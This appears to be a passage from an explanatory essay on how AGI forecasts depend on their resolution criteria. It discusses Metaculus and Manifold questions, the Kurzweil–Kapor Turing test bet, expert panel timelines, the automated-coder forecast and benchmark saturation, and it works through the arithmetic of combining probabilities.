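| Learning or handling | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model car from written instructions |

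A single system must meet all four requirements. It must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. According to the wording Matuschak quotes, this clause is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised subsystems, not to test introspection. In the adversarial test, according to the copy of the criteria on Longterm Wiki, the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants.

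On Metaculus's list of questions in July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025 when the play-money prediction market Manifold opened its question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* The date is now almost three years later, even though models have improved enormously. The median for the first general AI system was about half a century away in 2020, fell to around 2031 by the end of 2024, and has barely moved since.

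A forecast with four requirements comes true only when a system has met all four. If a system had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one by 2030, it would have only a 41 per cent chance of meeting them all. For weakly general AI, the last requirement to be met may have little to do with ability. Current models can easily do the pronoun puzzles and the SAT. But the Loebner contest ended in 2019 without awarding silver, so Metaculus's administrators have to judge what would have won it, and they have read it as an adversarial test with well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one. Somebody also has to run the video game experiment and publish the result, which a company with a product to sell has little reason to do.

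The stronger question also depends on robotics, because the machine must assemble a model car. A machine that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car would not satisfy it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria and has shown an expected year of 2036. Part of the difference from Metaculus may be that Manifold's figure is an average, which a few very late guesses pull later than a median.

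### A bet on 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out rules that are far stricter than Turing's five minutes with an average interrogator. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to meet two conditions:

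- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two of the people.

Suppose the computer were so good that the judges could only guess, and that each judge called the lowest-ranked candidate the machine. The computer would then meet both conditions at least half the time, because at least two of the four candidates always reach the required rank. Even a perfect imitator could therefore fail a trial by chance. Each session contains at least three trials, and the general rules don't specify whether the computer must pass one or all of them. If its chance of passing each trial were exactly half, it would pass at least one of three 88 per cent of the time and all three 13 per cent. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third has to settle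 such details.

In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters together give Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning his bet with Mitchell Kapor. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* shows 60 per cent, though the two figures may come from different dates.

The same Metaculus page lists a question about Suleyman's test, which requires an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Forecasters give that only a 12 per cent chance of happening before 2030. Writers have offered both this test and the one in the Kurzweil bet as signs that machines have reached an important level of ability, but by the same deadline a pass looks likely in the Kurzweil bet and unlikely in Suleyman's test. The two forecasts come from different groups, and only 62 people forecast Suleyman's test. Somebody would also have to attempt that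 test in public, whereas the Kurzweil bet guarantees a final session in 2029.

### What a panel will agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026 about AGI, which has to meet these conditions:

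- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This criterion is easier to meet than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, but it is harder than matching an ordinary worker. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

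It would be a mistake to report this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, because the date applies only if AGI arrives this century. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40 per cent. For an overall chance of 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5 per cent. That lies halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the even chance comes in about 2057.

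Multiplying panel medians is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Three imaginary experts show how far off the result can be:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it arrives | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

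Multiplying the medians gives 40 per cent, but the median of the experts' own overall probabilities is 25 per cent. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the 80 per cent is not quite the chance that it will exist. Someone who is sure that a machine will meet the definition, but expects most of the panel to deny it, should give a low number. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected an earlier report that had presented answers to a question of this kind as plain probabilities. The definition also varies. A footnote in the 2026 post describes AGI as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile.

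The same experts gave an even chance that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI. They also gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, which would make it transformative AI, but their figures imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't exactly comparable, but many of the experts seem to think AI could transform the world before it can beat the best professionals in every office job.

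The survey respondents' near-term forecasts were probably too slow. They expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

A looser definition gives a much earlier date. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll that asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22 per cent said such a system already existed, and another 44 per cent expected one within five years. The sample is small and the poll asked different researchers, so the definition can't account for the whole difference from 2050.

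Experts can disagree widely even when the criterion is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

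### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a much narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder". *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The group's scenario *AI 2027* had put autonomous coding in 2027. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that a later revision moved it to the early 2030s. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029, and by April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028. In the summer the AI Futures Project made its dates slightly earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", though an intelligence explosion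 is a different event from an automated coder. Kokotajlo's date moved by more than a year while the definition of the automated coder stayed the same, so new evidence and modelling caused that change.

The group's simplest model starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in the summer of 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The wait is then

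5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to the spring of 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the exact threshold matters little. The estimate of present uplift matters much more. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the wait would be about 44 months. His estimates rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, and he thinks they probably exaggerate.

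The group also tried two other methods, based on time horizons and on revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Since the summer, the forecasts have applied only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would delay the automated coder without making the forecasts wrong. Brendan, another of the forecasters, gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. None of these dates is for AGI, which the group defines separately as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder in 2028 is compatible with the expert panel's forecast of AGI in 2050, but the AI Futures Project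 expects a much shorter gap because automated coders would speed up AI research.

### How a criterion fails a forecaster

A system can meet a criterion in a way that nobody intended. A company could train one network specifically on SAT papers, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The network might count as "unified" for Metaculus because it could do all of these and talk about them, yet be no better than before at anything else. A forecaster who had expected a generally capable machine would then be scored as correct, even though no such machine had been built.

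Other criteria saturate, meaning that every leading model scores close to the maximum. The test then no longer separates the models, and a forecaster learns little from further results. The pronoun puzzles and the SAT reached that point years before anyone could settle the Metaculus question that includes them.

Sometimes a criterion's wording makes it impossible to judge whether it has been met. Manifold's market on weak AGI required "industry experts" to agree that it had arrived, and one trader refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased. The automated coder criterion is hard to judge because it depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between all its engineers and all its AI, a choice no company faces. Internal records might help, but outsiders seldom see them.

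People may also reject a criterion once a machine has met it. Traders can bet on this in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, whose creator will decide whether the system that satisfies Metaculus's stronger question deserves to be called AGI. A handful of traders have put the chance that it won't deserve the name at 76 per cent. Kurzweil rejected a claim made before his own deadline. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he was unimpressed by Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that fooled ten judges in London, and expected a long period of dubious claims. Rejection can be reasonable, because people learn from a machine's success how little the test required, as they did with chess. It looks like evasion only if the critic had earlier accepted the test.

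Test conditions can decide a forecast even when the wording seems exact. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026):

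| Software connecting the model to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| The foundation's standard version, the same for every company | 62.7% |
| A version with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view | 99.9% |

On that day's results, someone who had bet that an AI would score 90 per cent by the end of 2026 would win if the 99.9 per cent score counted, but would not yet win if the 62.7 per cent score did. The foundation uses 62.7 per cent to compare models, which is sensible because it leaves out each company's extra software. An employer would care more about 99.9 per cent, since it can use a model with whatever software suits it. OpenAI concluded that Astra had saturated the benchmark, and the foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. A resolution criterion should therefore state which software the system may use, the budget and the number of attempts.

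### One system under many criteria

Suppose that a company sells a system with the following properties:

- It does 92 per cent of the tasks in every remote office occupation, including programming, as well as an average professional and at half the cost.
- An employee has to check its work, because one result in twenty contains a serious error.
- It can't control a robot.
- In five minutes of typed conversation, average interrogators pick it as the human half the time, but well-informed judges expose it within two hours.
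- Companies use it for 3 per cent of all working hours, and world output is growing by 3 per cent a year.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 forecast | Met | It wins more than 30% of five-minute games |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Not met | Well-informed judges expose it within two hours |
| Nilsson's employment test, counting remote office tasks | 92% | It does these tasks acceptably |
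| Nilsson's employment test, counting whole jobs | Close to 0% | Each job still needs a person to catch serious errors |
| Chen and colleagues' AGI | Arguably met | They require almost all cognitive tasks, but neither perfection nor a body |
| OpenAI's charter | Not met | It needs supervision, and it matches people instead of outperforming them |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | Not met | It can't do physical work and isn't unaided |
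| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Probably not met | It would fail an adversarial Turing test |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Not met | It can't assemble the model car either |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Not met | It equals the average professional, not one at the 90th percentile |
| Automated coder | Unclear | A company might value its speed more than its engineers, or might need them to catch errors |
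| Growth of more than 30% a year | Not met | Few companies use it, and people still do the checking |

One change to the system or its use would alter some verdicts but not others. If companies used it for half of all working hours, growth might rise, but the system would be no closer to HLMI. If it became as good as the best tenth of professionals, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would have reason to call it AGI even if few people used it. A robot arm might let it build the model car without making it better at office work.

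### One fixed criterion or several

A single criterion, fixed in advance, makes forecasts comparable over time. AI Impacts has kept the same definition of HLMI since 2016, so the shift in its forecast from 2061 to 2042 reflects a change in what researchers expect or in which researchers answer, not in the event being forecast. A single criterion also leaves less room for choosing a convenient date afterwards, because a forecaster who has named ten events can usually point to one that happened on time.

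Using several criteria protects against the failure of any one of them. If a company games a benchmark, its score will rise but its results in employers' trials won't improve, and the mismatch is evidence of the gaming. Several criteria also help people find out what they disagree about. Two forecasters might both expect an automated coder by 2029, while one expects 30 per cent economic growth by 2035 and the other thinks it will never happen. They disagree about adoption and bottlenecks, so more evidence about programming won't settle their argument. Governments also need several criteria because they have to prepare for cyberattacks at one level of capability and mass unemployment at another.

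Forecasts for several criteria can also be checked against each other, which a single date doesn't allow. If one event requires another, it can't be more likely than the other to happen by a given year. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also match top programmers, so a forecaster shouldn't give it a higher chance by 2030 than an AI that only has to match top programmers. The AI Impacts respondents would have failed this kind of check as a group, because they gave machines that can do every task a better chance than machines that can do every job.

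The case for using several criteria is stronger if the forecaster publishes a probability and date for every criterion in advance and later reports every result. Combining the results into one score would recreate the problem with Metaculus's four-part questions, where a video game can delay the date even after the other three parts are met. It still makes sense to keep one old criterion with its original wording, even a flawed one like HLMI, because forecasters can measure how far opinion has moved only if the question stays the same.
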